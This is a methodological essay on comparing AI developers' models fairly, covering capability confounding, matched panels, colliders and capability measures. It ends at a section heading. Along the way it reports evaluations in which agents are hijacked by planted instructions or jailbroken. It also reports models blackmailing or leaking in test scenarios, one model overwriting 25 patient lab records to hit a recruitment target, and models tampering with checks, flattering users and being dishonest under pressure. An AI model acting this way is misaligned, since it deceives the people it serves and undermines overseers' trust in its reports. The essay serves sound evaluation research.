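# Comparing AI developers fairly: capability matching and the design of model panels

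## Why a plain comparison of developers' models can mislead

In comparative evaluations of AI developers, researchers give the same tests to language models from several companies or countries to see whether one group's models behave differently from another's. Governments use these evaluations to judge foreign technology, and buyers use them to choose a product. The main finding is usually that models from X are less safe, or more biased, than models from Y. But the two groups rarely differ only in who made them. Often one group is also more capable, and capability by itself can change how a model behaves.

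A typical case is the evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to drop its refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took the results to show that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

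That is a lot to conclude from three models by one company. In the same evaluation, CAISI also found that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. So the two groups differed in capability as well as origin. Capability could plausibly explain part of the hijacking result, since an agent has to notice that an instruction in an email did not come from its user. It explains the party narratives much less well, and 94% against 8% is a very wide gap to attribute to capability alone. But these are guesses, and a comparison between unequal models can't test them.

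### Terms

A model's developer is the organisation that trained and released it. Origin means the developer, or the developer's country, when a study is trying to measure its effect. Origin can be hard to assign because anyone can retrain a published model and publish the result. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) covers 1,981 US and Chinese models, of which 1,792 are such community versions, and counts each of those under the country of the model it builds on. Under this rule, if an American hobbyist retrains a model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, the result counts as Chinese.

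The rule makes sense for tracing an ecosystem, but it is doubtful for studying behaviour. Developers first train a model to predict text, then post-train it to shape how it answers and acts. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further post-training Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Two models can therefore share their whole first stage of training and still act differently.

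Capability is how well a model can perform tasks when it is trying to. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Behaviour is what a model tends to do where it could act otherwise, such as refusing, deceiving or taking sides. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese model, separates the two. CAISI ran the leading US models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off for the capability tests, so that refusals would not lower the scores, and switched on for the security tests. Capability and behaviour can still be hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that obeys a planted instruction may be compliant, or may not have understood where the instruction came from.

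A panel is the set of models that one study tests together. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests 24 models, 12 from seven US developers and 12 from nine Chinese ones.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code, and from models such as Claude and GPT, which users can reach only through a programming interface. An endpoint is the particular hosted service through which someone queries a model. A popular open-weight model may have a dozen endpoints, run by different companies with different settings.

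### How a difference can appear from nothing

Suppose weak models misbehave in 10% of tests and strong models in 30%, regardless of who made them. Country A has eight strong models and two weak ones, while country B has two strong models and eight weak ones. A researcher tests all twenty and averages the results by country.

| | Strong models (30% misbehaviour) | Weak models (10% misbehaviour) | Country average |
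|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 2 | 26% |
| Country B | 2 | 8 | 14% |

Suppose strong models misbehave 30% of the time and weak models 10%, whichever country they come from. If country A has eight strong models and two weak ones, its average is (8 × 30 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 26%. If country B has two strong models and eight weak ones, its average is (2 × 30 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 14%. A's models appear to misbehave almost twice as often, even though origin has no effect. The gap comes entirely from the mix of strong and weak models. It equals the difference in the share of strong models times the difference between the strong and weak misbehaviour rates: (0.8 − 0.2) × (30 − 10) = 12 points.

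Capability is a confounder here, a variable linked to both origin and behaviour that can create a false difference between origins. Adding more models in the same proportions does not remove that difference. With a hundred models per country, the gap stays at 12 points and the error bars shrink, so the false finding looks more certain.

A confounder can also hide a real difference. Suppose country B's developers are a little careless, so that their models misbehave 5 percentage points more often than A's at each level of capability, 35% for the strong models and 15% for the weak. B's average rises to 19%, still well below A's 26%, even though B's models are worse at both levels. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

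Readers also can't correct for capability by rule of thumb, because greater capability may improve or worsen a model's results. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the weaker models did worse. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) suggests the opposite for some behaviours. It tested 18 models and put most of them in its lowest risk zone for scheming and for self-replication. The exceptions were certain reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so tend to score higher on mathematics and code.

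### What else travels with origin

Capability is the confounder that gets the most attention, but several other things tend to differ between developers at the same time.

- Open or closed weights. In Shanghai AI Lab's panel all eight Chinese models were open-weight. Five of the nine US models were closed, and the other four all belonged to Meta's Llama family. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, the closed US models scored between 34.6 and 61.2, the Llama models between 4.9 and 18.9, and the Chinese models anywhere from 6.7 to 50.3. An average for "US models" in that panel describes neither kind of US model.
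- Release date. If one country's developers trail by some months, two models with equal scores will usually have different release dates, and the developer of the later one has had more time to train against known jailbreaks.
- Product tier. Companies sell a flagship alongside smaller, cheaper versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A study that takes one company's flagship and another's budget model is comparing tiers.
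- Price, though not always in the same direction. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open model that scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. A year earlier CAISI had found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for a similar level of performance.
- The main training language. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Whether the cause is the Chinese training text or a deliberate choice in post-training, a study in English alone would have rated the same model quite differently from a study in Chinese.
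- Hosting. For its GLM-5.2 assessment CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own servers. It warned that other endpoints might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. In that evaluation hosting and country lined up perfectly.

Rival companies in the same country also differ in most of these ways. Two developers in San Francisco may well train on the same languages, but they may release their models in different months and charge different prices.

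### How US and Chinese models stand now

US and Chinese models differ in capability, and which side is ahead depends on which models a study includes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which tracks model capability over time on one scale, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country, had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The US side therefore has the more capable model in a study that compares Claude with Kimi, but limiting the study to open-weight models, perhaps for fairness, can give the Chinese side the advantage.

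The gap looks different on other measures. On version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite of current benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points in October and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 58. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, so there was no equally capable Chinese model to compare with the strongest US ones. Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, measures preference more than ability. In its overall ranking for 16 to 22 November, as summarised in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the highest-placed Chinese model was Kimi K3, which came 22nd with 1488 points to the leader's 1527. On the usual reading of such scores, the leader would win only about 56% of votes between the two.

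For most of the time since 2023, comparing the American and Chinese flagship models has meant comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in data running to December 2025 that US developers had made every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. This mismatch was avoidable, since there are plenty of models to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, counted 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68.

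### Three questions that readers mix up

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a model can mostly ignore it. If DeepSeek's model complies with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a company about to build a public chatbot on it has a problem, whether the cause is weak capability, careless post-training or something about Chinese AI. The company needs a recent test of the exact model at the exact endpoint it plans to use. A national average doesn't help, because the company is deploying one specific model.

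A regulator, or a customer who expects to stay with one supplier through several releases, wants to know which developer's practices produce better-behaved models. A plain average can obscure this because it also depends on the mix of strong and weak models. In the invented example, country B's average is as low as 14% because most of its models are weak. If its developers catch up, so that eight of their ten models are strong, the average will rise to 26% even though no one has become less careful. Someone who chose B for its low average, taking it as evidence of care, would have been misled.

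In his remark about foreign AI, Lutnick assumed that a country's models share a trait. Testing one company's models cannot show whether they do, however large the gap. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, publicly known attacks never succeeded in hijacking it, and it appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the evaluation, though less robust than closed US models. Chinese origin alone therefore does not explain why DeepSeek's agents were so easy to hijack in 2025. The national pattern held up better on sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but still far more than the US models. Hosting may explain part of that difference, since CAISI ran the US models with their developers' outer safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filter that Z.ai may apply on its own service.

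Martorell and colleagues came closer to a proper test of a shared national trait. They asked 12 US and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The two groups turned out to have similar average scores on two capability benchmarks, 58.2 for the US and 60.4 for China. The researchers detected no effect of the developer's country on how often models refused. The estimated odds of refusal were 2.3 times as high for the Chinese models, though CAISI's jailbreak figures might suggest the opposite. But individual models' refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, and with that much spread among 24 models, even a twofold difference in odds between the countries could be chance (p = 0.067).

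## What a comparison at equal capability asks, and when it is the right question

Martorell and colleagues could compare the two countries directly because their American and Chinese models happened to be about equally capable. In most panels, the groups differ in capability. Researchers usually deal with this by matching, which means they either pick models so that the groups have similar capability (a matched panel) or adjust for capability statistically. They then compare behaviour to answer the hypothetical question of whether two developers' models would still behave differently if they were equally good at tasks.

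The case for matching rests on four premises:

1. The groups differ in capability.
2. Capability affects the behaviour in question.
3. Capability is not itself a route by which the developer affects that behaviour.
4. Each group has some models as capable as some in the other.

If capability is the same in both groups, or doesn't affect the behaviour, matching discards models for no benefit. If developers influence behaviour partly through how capable they make their models, matching removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. And if one group's weakest model is more capable than the other's best, no models can be matched.

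### Whether the groups differ in capability

This depends on the panel, so a researcher has to check it in each panel. A gap between countries' frontier models is weak evidence about a panel of mid-sized models.

Groups of models can differ in capability even when their averages nearly match, as they did for Martorell and colleagues. Two models that both score 60 have the same average as one that scores 40 and one that scores 80. This difference doesn't matter if behaviour changes steadily with capability, but it confounds the comparison if behaviour changes abruptly at some level, for example once a model can tell an instruction in an email from one given by its user.

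### Whether capability affects behaviour

The evidence goes both ways, and a lot depends on which behaviour the researcher measures.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to settle the matter in *Safetywashing*. They collected results on twelve capability benchmarks for 26 chat models and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variation). They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between this score and the score on each of several safety benchmarks. The correlation is +1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Here, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

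| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
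| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The more capable chat models of 2024 scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge and were also more sycophantic. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are much like exams, where a wrong answer usually reflects missing knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does. Ren and colleagues noted this distinction between knowledge and propensity but warned against relying on it without measurement. Their warning seems wise, because one of the two bias tests correlates positively with capability and the other negatively. They tested Llama 2, Mixtral and other models of that time, so the exact figures are out of date.

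*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it believes. It reports that, across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (training compute had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty).

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the test most directly relevant to matching, because they measured the same models' capability and behaviour under one protocol. They began with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. Their capability measure averages standardised scores on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They compared this measure with three outcomes: success on 40 multi-turn retail tasks,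 restraint in 100 fictional decisions where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, and refusal of 50 forbidden requests under each of three jailbreaks. They later added newer models and repeated the two safety tests.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | After adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
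| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation of −0.44 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07. Newer models may really be different, or the original figure may have been mostly luck. We can't tell which from these data, because the interval for the change also includes zero. There is stronger evidence that capability on this panel correlated far more with task success than with restraint. On the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and the gap stayed large whichever developer Wang and colleagues left out.

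They also give a good reason to distrust small panels. After seven models, two of their safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also used seven models.

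#### Looking within one developer

A correlation across developers can partly reflect differences in safety training, because companies with stronger models may also do more of it, or less. Comparing models by the same developer removes some of this problem. Wang and colleagues found correlations between capability and restraint from blackmail and leaking of +0.71 among five Anthropic models and +0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from the French company Mistral. These groups are tiny, and four models would line up perfectly in one direction or the other by chance one time in twelve. Still, the average across six developers was −0.14, and we wouldn't expect such a spread if capability always made models better behaved or always made them worse.

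*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents targets they could not honestly meet. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.7 dismissed the other patients' lab results as data entry errors and overwrote 25 records. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model committed such violations in 36.2% of runs and the smaller one in 28.8%. Among Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 models the order was reversed, with 28.8% for the flagship and 43.8% for a much smaller model. The gpt-oss difference is six runs out of 80 and could easily be chance, while the Qwen difference is twelve runs. Newer models committed more violations than their predecessors in four product families and fewer in five.

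Larger models did worse more consistently in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies models that silently depart from the task a user set. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the measured gap in faithfulness rose from 12.7 to 44.3 percentage points on safety-related items and from 12.5 to 29.9 on capability items. The safety gap grew faster with size than the capability gap in four of the five model families.

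The relationship between capability and safety scores may also flatten among stronger models. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 messages written as if from people whose circumstances rule out the standard advice, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. A grader model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it was feasible for that person and on whether it was safe to follow. The four weakest models scored about 2 on safety and under 2 on feasibility. The other eleven scored between 2.6 and 3.1 on safety, although their feasibility scores ranged from 2.7 to 4.2. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised feasibility by 0.71 and lowered safety by 0.09. If this pattern is general, matching on capability matters much more among weak models than among strong ones.

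#### Evidence that capability helps, or does nothing

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, found that more capable agents were safer. They ran 13 agents through long tasks with ambiguous instructions or hostile users, and those that followed instructions better also tended to stay safe throughout. Claude 4.5 Sonnet stayed safe in about 79% of the runs that counted, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3%. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama, about nine times larger, stayed safe in only 5%, while the rate doubled from 34% for GPT-5 to 68% for GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.1 improvement looks more like a change in safety training than a change in ability, though the study did not separate the two.

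*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten models in ten languages, shows how such a correlation can vanish. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated with fewer successful attacks, at −0.47. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A given model was no easier to attack in the languages where it was relatively weak. The subtraction also removes the overall differences between models, so stronger models may still be harder to attack. But the result does show that the −0.47 came from differences between the averages, which reflect capability along with everything else that distinguishes one model or language from another.

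Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to remove capability from the test itself. They give each agent a task and two tools, both supposedly able to complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and messages about things like deadlines and budgets put the agent under growing pressure. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent gives in and uses the forbidden tool. Both tools are easy to use, so the score depends little on skill. When asked beforehand, the models almost always said they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool.

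OpenAI's o3 gave in 10.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0%, although both were leading models of their day. Across 12 models, the correlation between safety and ratings on the voting site Arena was about 0.10. The caption of the relevant figure instead gives 0.10 as the correlation with unsafe behaviour, but the difference hardly matters when the correlation is this small. With so few models, a measured 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6, and Arena ratings are only a rough guide to ability. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that capability is largely decoupled from propensity, but 12 models are too few to establish that.

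Capability can also affect a bias without affecting the overall rate of refusal. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused requests to shift power more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. With each additional standard deviation of capability, the odds ratio of refusal between agent and human users rose by a factor of 1.20, compared with 1.04 on control requests that shifted no power. These two factors did not differ significantly, so the effect of capability may not be specific to power requests.

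#### Why the sign varies

Weak models can look bad because they fail to notice a problem, but they can also look good because they fail to carry out the harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could never have helped to design a weapon. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that Wang and colleagues reran, an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The safest of 18 models on that measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest.

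Li and colleagues' results show some sign of the same thing. Their graders scored each run from 0 to 5 and reserved 3 and above for intentional violations. Llama 4 Maverick looks better behaved than GPT-5.5 by its rate of intentional violations (16.2% against 21.2%) but worse by its average severity (1.68 against 0.71). Even if every one of Llama's intentional violations had scored 5, they would account for only 0.81 of its average. The rest must come from runs scoring below 3, a range that includes negligence.

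Researchers therefore can't look up the effect of capability and subtract it. They have to estimate it for the behaviour they are studying, using their own panel of models. An estimate near zero from a dozen models is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, so it is still worth checking whether matching models on capability changes the answer.

### Whether capability is part of what the developer does

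The next difficulty is about causes. A confounder influences both which developer's models end up in which part of the test and how models behave. A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, as capability does if a model's origin affects its capability, which then affects its behaviour.

In the earlier example, the invented country A has eight strong models and two weak ones, and B has the reverse. If the researcher happened to pick mostly A's flagships and B's budget models, that choice produced the gap in capability, and matching rightly removes it. But if B's developers build mostly weak models because they have less compute, poorer data or less effective training methods, the developers produced the gap, and matching removes part of the result of their work. The numbers are identical in both cases, so a researcher can distinguish them only by knowing how the models came to be on the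 panel.

In most real comparisons, capability is at least partly a mediator, because a model's developer determines how capable it is. It therefore helps to separate two quantities.

The total effect of origin is how much a model's behaviour would change if B had made it instead of A, including any change that came from B making it stronger or weaker. The direct effect is how much its behaviour would change if B had made it but its capability stayed the same.

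Suppose planted instructions hijack developer A's agents 50% of the time when the agents score zero on some capability scale, and that this rate falls by half a percentage point for each point they score. At the same score, the rate for developer B's agents is 6 percentage points higher. A's typical model scores 80 and B's scores 60.

- A's hijacking rate is 50 − 0.5 × 80 = 10%.
- B's hijacking rate is 50 − 0.5 × 60 + 6 = 26%.

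The total effect is 16 points, of which 10 come through capability (0.5 × 20) and 6 are direct. A perfectly matched comparison gives 6. Reporting that 6 as the effect of choosing B over A would understate the effect by more than half. Treating the full 16 as evidence of careless safety training would overstate the evidence by even more.

The direct effect can also vary with capability. Suppose that capability lowers B's rate faster than A's, so that B's rate is 74 − 0.8 × score and A's is still 50 − 0.5 × score. B's typical model still has a rate of 26% and A's a rate of 10%, as before. At a score of 60 the direct effect is again 6 points, since A's rate there would be 20%. At a score of 80 both rates are 10% and the direct effect is zero. Wang and colleagues found different slopes within developers, which suggest that this may happen in practice, although the estimates are noisy. A matched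 result should therefore be reported with the level of capability at which it holds.

With countries, the answer also depends on what the researcher means by origin, which can include both trouble getting chips and rules about political content. A researcher studying the effect of the content rules can match on capability to remove much of the chip shortage's influence. A researcher studying how models from that country will behave in use would keep that influence in the comparison. The choice probably matters little for the repetition of party narratives, but it could matter a lot for hijacking.

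### How matching can create a difference

Matching can also produce a difference between developers even when nothing they do differently affects the behaviour. This can happen when their models reach the same score by different routes.

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points with each unit of scale (more parameters and data) or of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for passing automatic checks on tasks. Suppose each unit of reinforcement learning also adds 5 percentage points to a base cheating rate of 5%, because a model can learn to pass a check without doing the work. Developer A can afford five units of scale and developer B three. Each releases four models, with one to four units of reinforcement learning.

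| Units of reinforcement learning | Score of A's model | Score of B's model | Cheating rate, either developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 15% |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 20% |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 25% |

Developer A's models and developer B's models each cheat 17.5% of the time on average. The developers use reinforcement learning in the same way, and it has the same effect on both sets of models. A comparison matched on capability can use only the models that score 60 or 70, because no other scores occur on both sides. At 60, A's model cheats 10% of the time and B's 20%. At 70, the rates are 15% and 25%. The matched comparison shows B to be 10 percentage points worse, while the unmatched one correctly shows no difference.

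Matching paired A's most lightly trained models with B's most heavily trained ones. Scale and reinforcement learning were unrelated across all the models, but among models with the same score, one with less scale must have had more reinforcement learning. Statisticians call capability a collider here because two arrows point to it in a causal diagram, and selecting on a collider makes its causes correlated. The 10-point difference is real for someone choosing between the two models that score 60, but it is wrong to treat it as a finding about how carefully B trains its models.

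It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because developers seldom publish how much reinforcement learning they used, and none of the studies above compares heavily and lightly trained models with equal scores. There is indirect evidence that how a model reaches its score matters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, the part that recurs when a model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of errors when models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, though in several settings larger models were more erratic. So if two models are equally accurate, the one that reasons longer may fail less predictably. Shanghai AI Lab's exceptions, the reasoning models that left its lowest risk zone, also fit the idea that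 how a model reaches its score matters.

A partial remedy is to match on the route as well, by comparing reasoning models only with reasoning models and large models only with large ones. This makes the panel smaller, but if a gap between developers shrinks sharply under the restriction, the route probably caused much of it.

### Whether equally capable models exist

Overlap is the range of capability in which every group has models. Rival companies in one country often overlap a good deal, because each sells both large and small models. The strongest American models are more capable than any Chinese model, so a matched comparison of the two countries has to leave them out. The comparison then covers only less capable models, so it is a poor guide to what the most capable systems might do.

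Regression can hide this problem because it produces a number even where one group has no models. It fits a line through each group's results and compares the lines at a common score. In the hijacking example, suppose all of A's models score above 70 and all of B's below 70. To compare the developers at 60, the researcher has to extend A's line below the scores of all its models. A comparison at 80 requires extending B's line above the scores of all its models. If the slopes differ as in the second version of the example, the estimated difference is 6 points at 60 and zero at 80. Neither estimate can be checked against test results, because A has no models at 60 and B has none at 80.

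### Which comparison answers which question

Equal capability is one of several ways to pair models. Each keeps one thing fixed and lets others vary.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Best against best | How do the strongest systems on each side behave? | Capability, price |
| Equal capability | Would the behaviour differ if the models were equally able? | Route to that ability, release date |
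| Equal price | What behaviour does a given budget buy? | Capability, discounts |
| Equal release date | What was each developer shipping at the same moment? | Capability, product tier |

A study usually cannot hold all of these fixed at once. If one side trails, models of equal capability have different release dates, and matching on date brings back the capability gap. Price is also hard to match on, because several companies may host the same open-weight model and charge different amounts for it.

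Comparing each side's best models is the right approach for a government worried about a rival's most powerful systems. But it can still mislead when the results are averaged by country. In Li and colleagues' tests, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI violated constraints in 0%, 21%, 44% and 63% of runs, an average of 32%. The main models of four Chinese developers did so in 25% to 36% of runs, an average of 31%. The tests left out DeepSeek because of the researchers' institutional policy. The two averages alone suggest that country of origin makes no difference, and they hide how widely the American companies differ from one another.

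Comparing models at equal capability is usually the best starting point for a claim about a developer's safety practices, provided the researcher also examines how each developer reached that capability. It is the wrong comparison for a claim about the risks of adopting a developer's products, because it leaves out weaknesses that would affect the adopter.

### The objection that nobody uses a matched panel

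Users meet actual products, so on this view a matched comparison swaps a fact about the world for a hypothetical.

This objection is right about using matched results for purchasing or for estimating harm. But anyone who accepts it should also give up the plain average over models, which counts a little-used model as heavily as a popular one. Martorell and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with each model weighted by its share of a month's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. One OpenAI model received 40% of the weight, so the panel of 24 carried about as much information as five equally popular models. Under these weights, models refused requests to take power from someone else more often in Hindi and French than in English, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the dominant OpenAI model. OpenRouter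 traffic also excludes the many people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through an app.

How often people make each kind of request also matters. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of a given kind of request that a model fails to refuse by how common that kind is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful requests. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real chats, so by this estimate users would get a hateful request past the model about six times as often as one about self-harm. A comparison of products that leaves out usage and demand is also hypothetical, because it describes a world in which people use every model equally and make every kind of request equally often.

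Many conclusions people draw from product tests go beyond the products tested. Buyers who adopt a procurement rule barring a developer for several years assume that the developer's next models will resemble its current ones. With hijacking rates of 10% for A and 26% for B, a buyer choosing today should take A. But if B's next model scores 80, its rate could be 16%, or 10%, the same as A's. Today's averages are consistent with both, so buyers setting a long-term rule need evidence on how B's models change as they become more capable.

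## Capability scales, and why they can disagree about who is equal

Matching models on capability requires choosing a measure of it, and that choice can decide which models count as equal. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the benchmarks in its technical report suggested it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A researcher comparing DeepSeek's safety with that of its American rivals would pair V4 Pro with different models depending on which result they believed.

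### What matching requires of a measure

A score can be good enough for a product page and still be too weak for matching. These properties matter most:

- The tasks are new to the models. A model that met the questions in training can answer from memory, so its score overstates how it would do on fresh ones.
- No model on the panel scores near the top or bottom of the range. Two models that both get 98% on an easy exam may be far apart on a hard one.
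- Every model works under the same conditions, such as the same tools and the same allowance for reasoning.
- The score comes with a margin of error. Without one, nobody can tell a match from a near miss.
- The score doesn't depend on the behaviour under study.

The behavior under study can itself distort a capability score. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether developer B's models cheat more than developer A's, and matches them on a coding benchmark that a model can pass by tampering with the checks. If B's models do cheat more, their scores will be inflated, and the researcher will pair them with models from A that are more able. Refusals have the opposite effect, because they lower a model's score and match it with less able models. This is why CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards for its capability tests. An index can also overlap with the outcome by accident. Ren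 and colleagues found that scores on the ETHICS benchmark rise closely with capability, but a researcher who included ETHICS in a capability index would be matching models partly on moral knowledge.

### The simpler measures

A single benchmark is the easiest measure to run under uniform conditions. But it covers a narrow range, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 87% for GPT-5.4 mini, 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6. The benchmark has only 198 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about four points, so it can hardly separate the three models. But on CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 is far ahead of the other two.

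Averaging several benchmarks widens the range, but a point on one test may not mean the same as a point on another, so percentage gaps are hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' performance shortfall fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Suppose one model solves 50% of tasks and another solves 47%. The second is 6% behind, and the first has 1.1 times its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the scores are 98% and 92%, the second is again 6% behind, but the first has over four times its odds. As models approach the maximum score on a set of tests, the percentage gap shrinks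 even if the gap in ability doesn't.

Human-preference ratings have no such ceiling, because users compare models with each other rather than with an answer key, but presentation also affects them. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. Answers with more bold text or a more varied vocabulary won more often. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48. It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better, because a longer answer may also be more complete, and the researchers found no evidence that adjusting brought the ranking closer to capability benchmarks. Users may well also vote against a refusal or for an answer that flatters them, so matching models on these ratings can mean matching them partly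 on the behaviour a researcher wants to compare.

Another approach is to measure the length of task a model can complete. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, then find the length at which a model succeeds at some fixed rate, such as half the time. This "time horizon" is easy to understand, but measuring it requires long tasks with human timings, so fewer models have one. It can also make a small gap look large. The blogger gleech cites horizons of 31 minutes for DeepSeek's R1 and 80 minutes for Anthropic's Opus 4 on software tasks. On Epoch AI's index, the same two models are only one to three points apart, depending on the version of R1. The best models have been gaining 14 points a year on that index.

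Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a poor guide to ability, though it has the advantage of not depending on how the model behaves. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3 and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking came out seven months later and scored six points higher on Epoch's index with about an eightieth of the compute. Training compute is also unknown or speculative for most of the leading closed models.

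### How item response theory builds a scale

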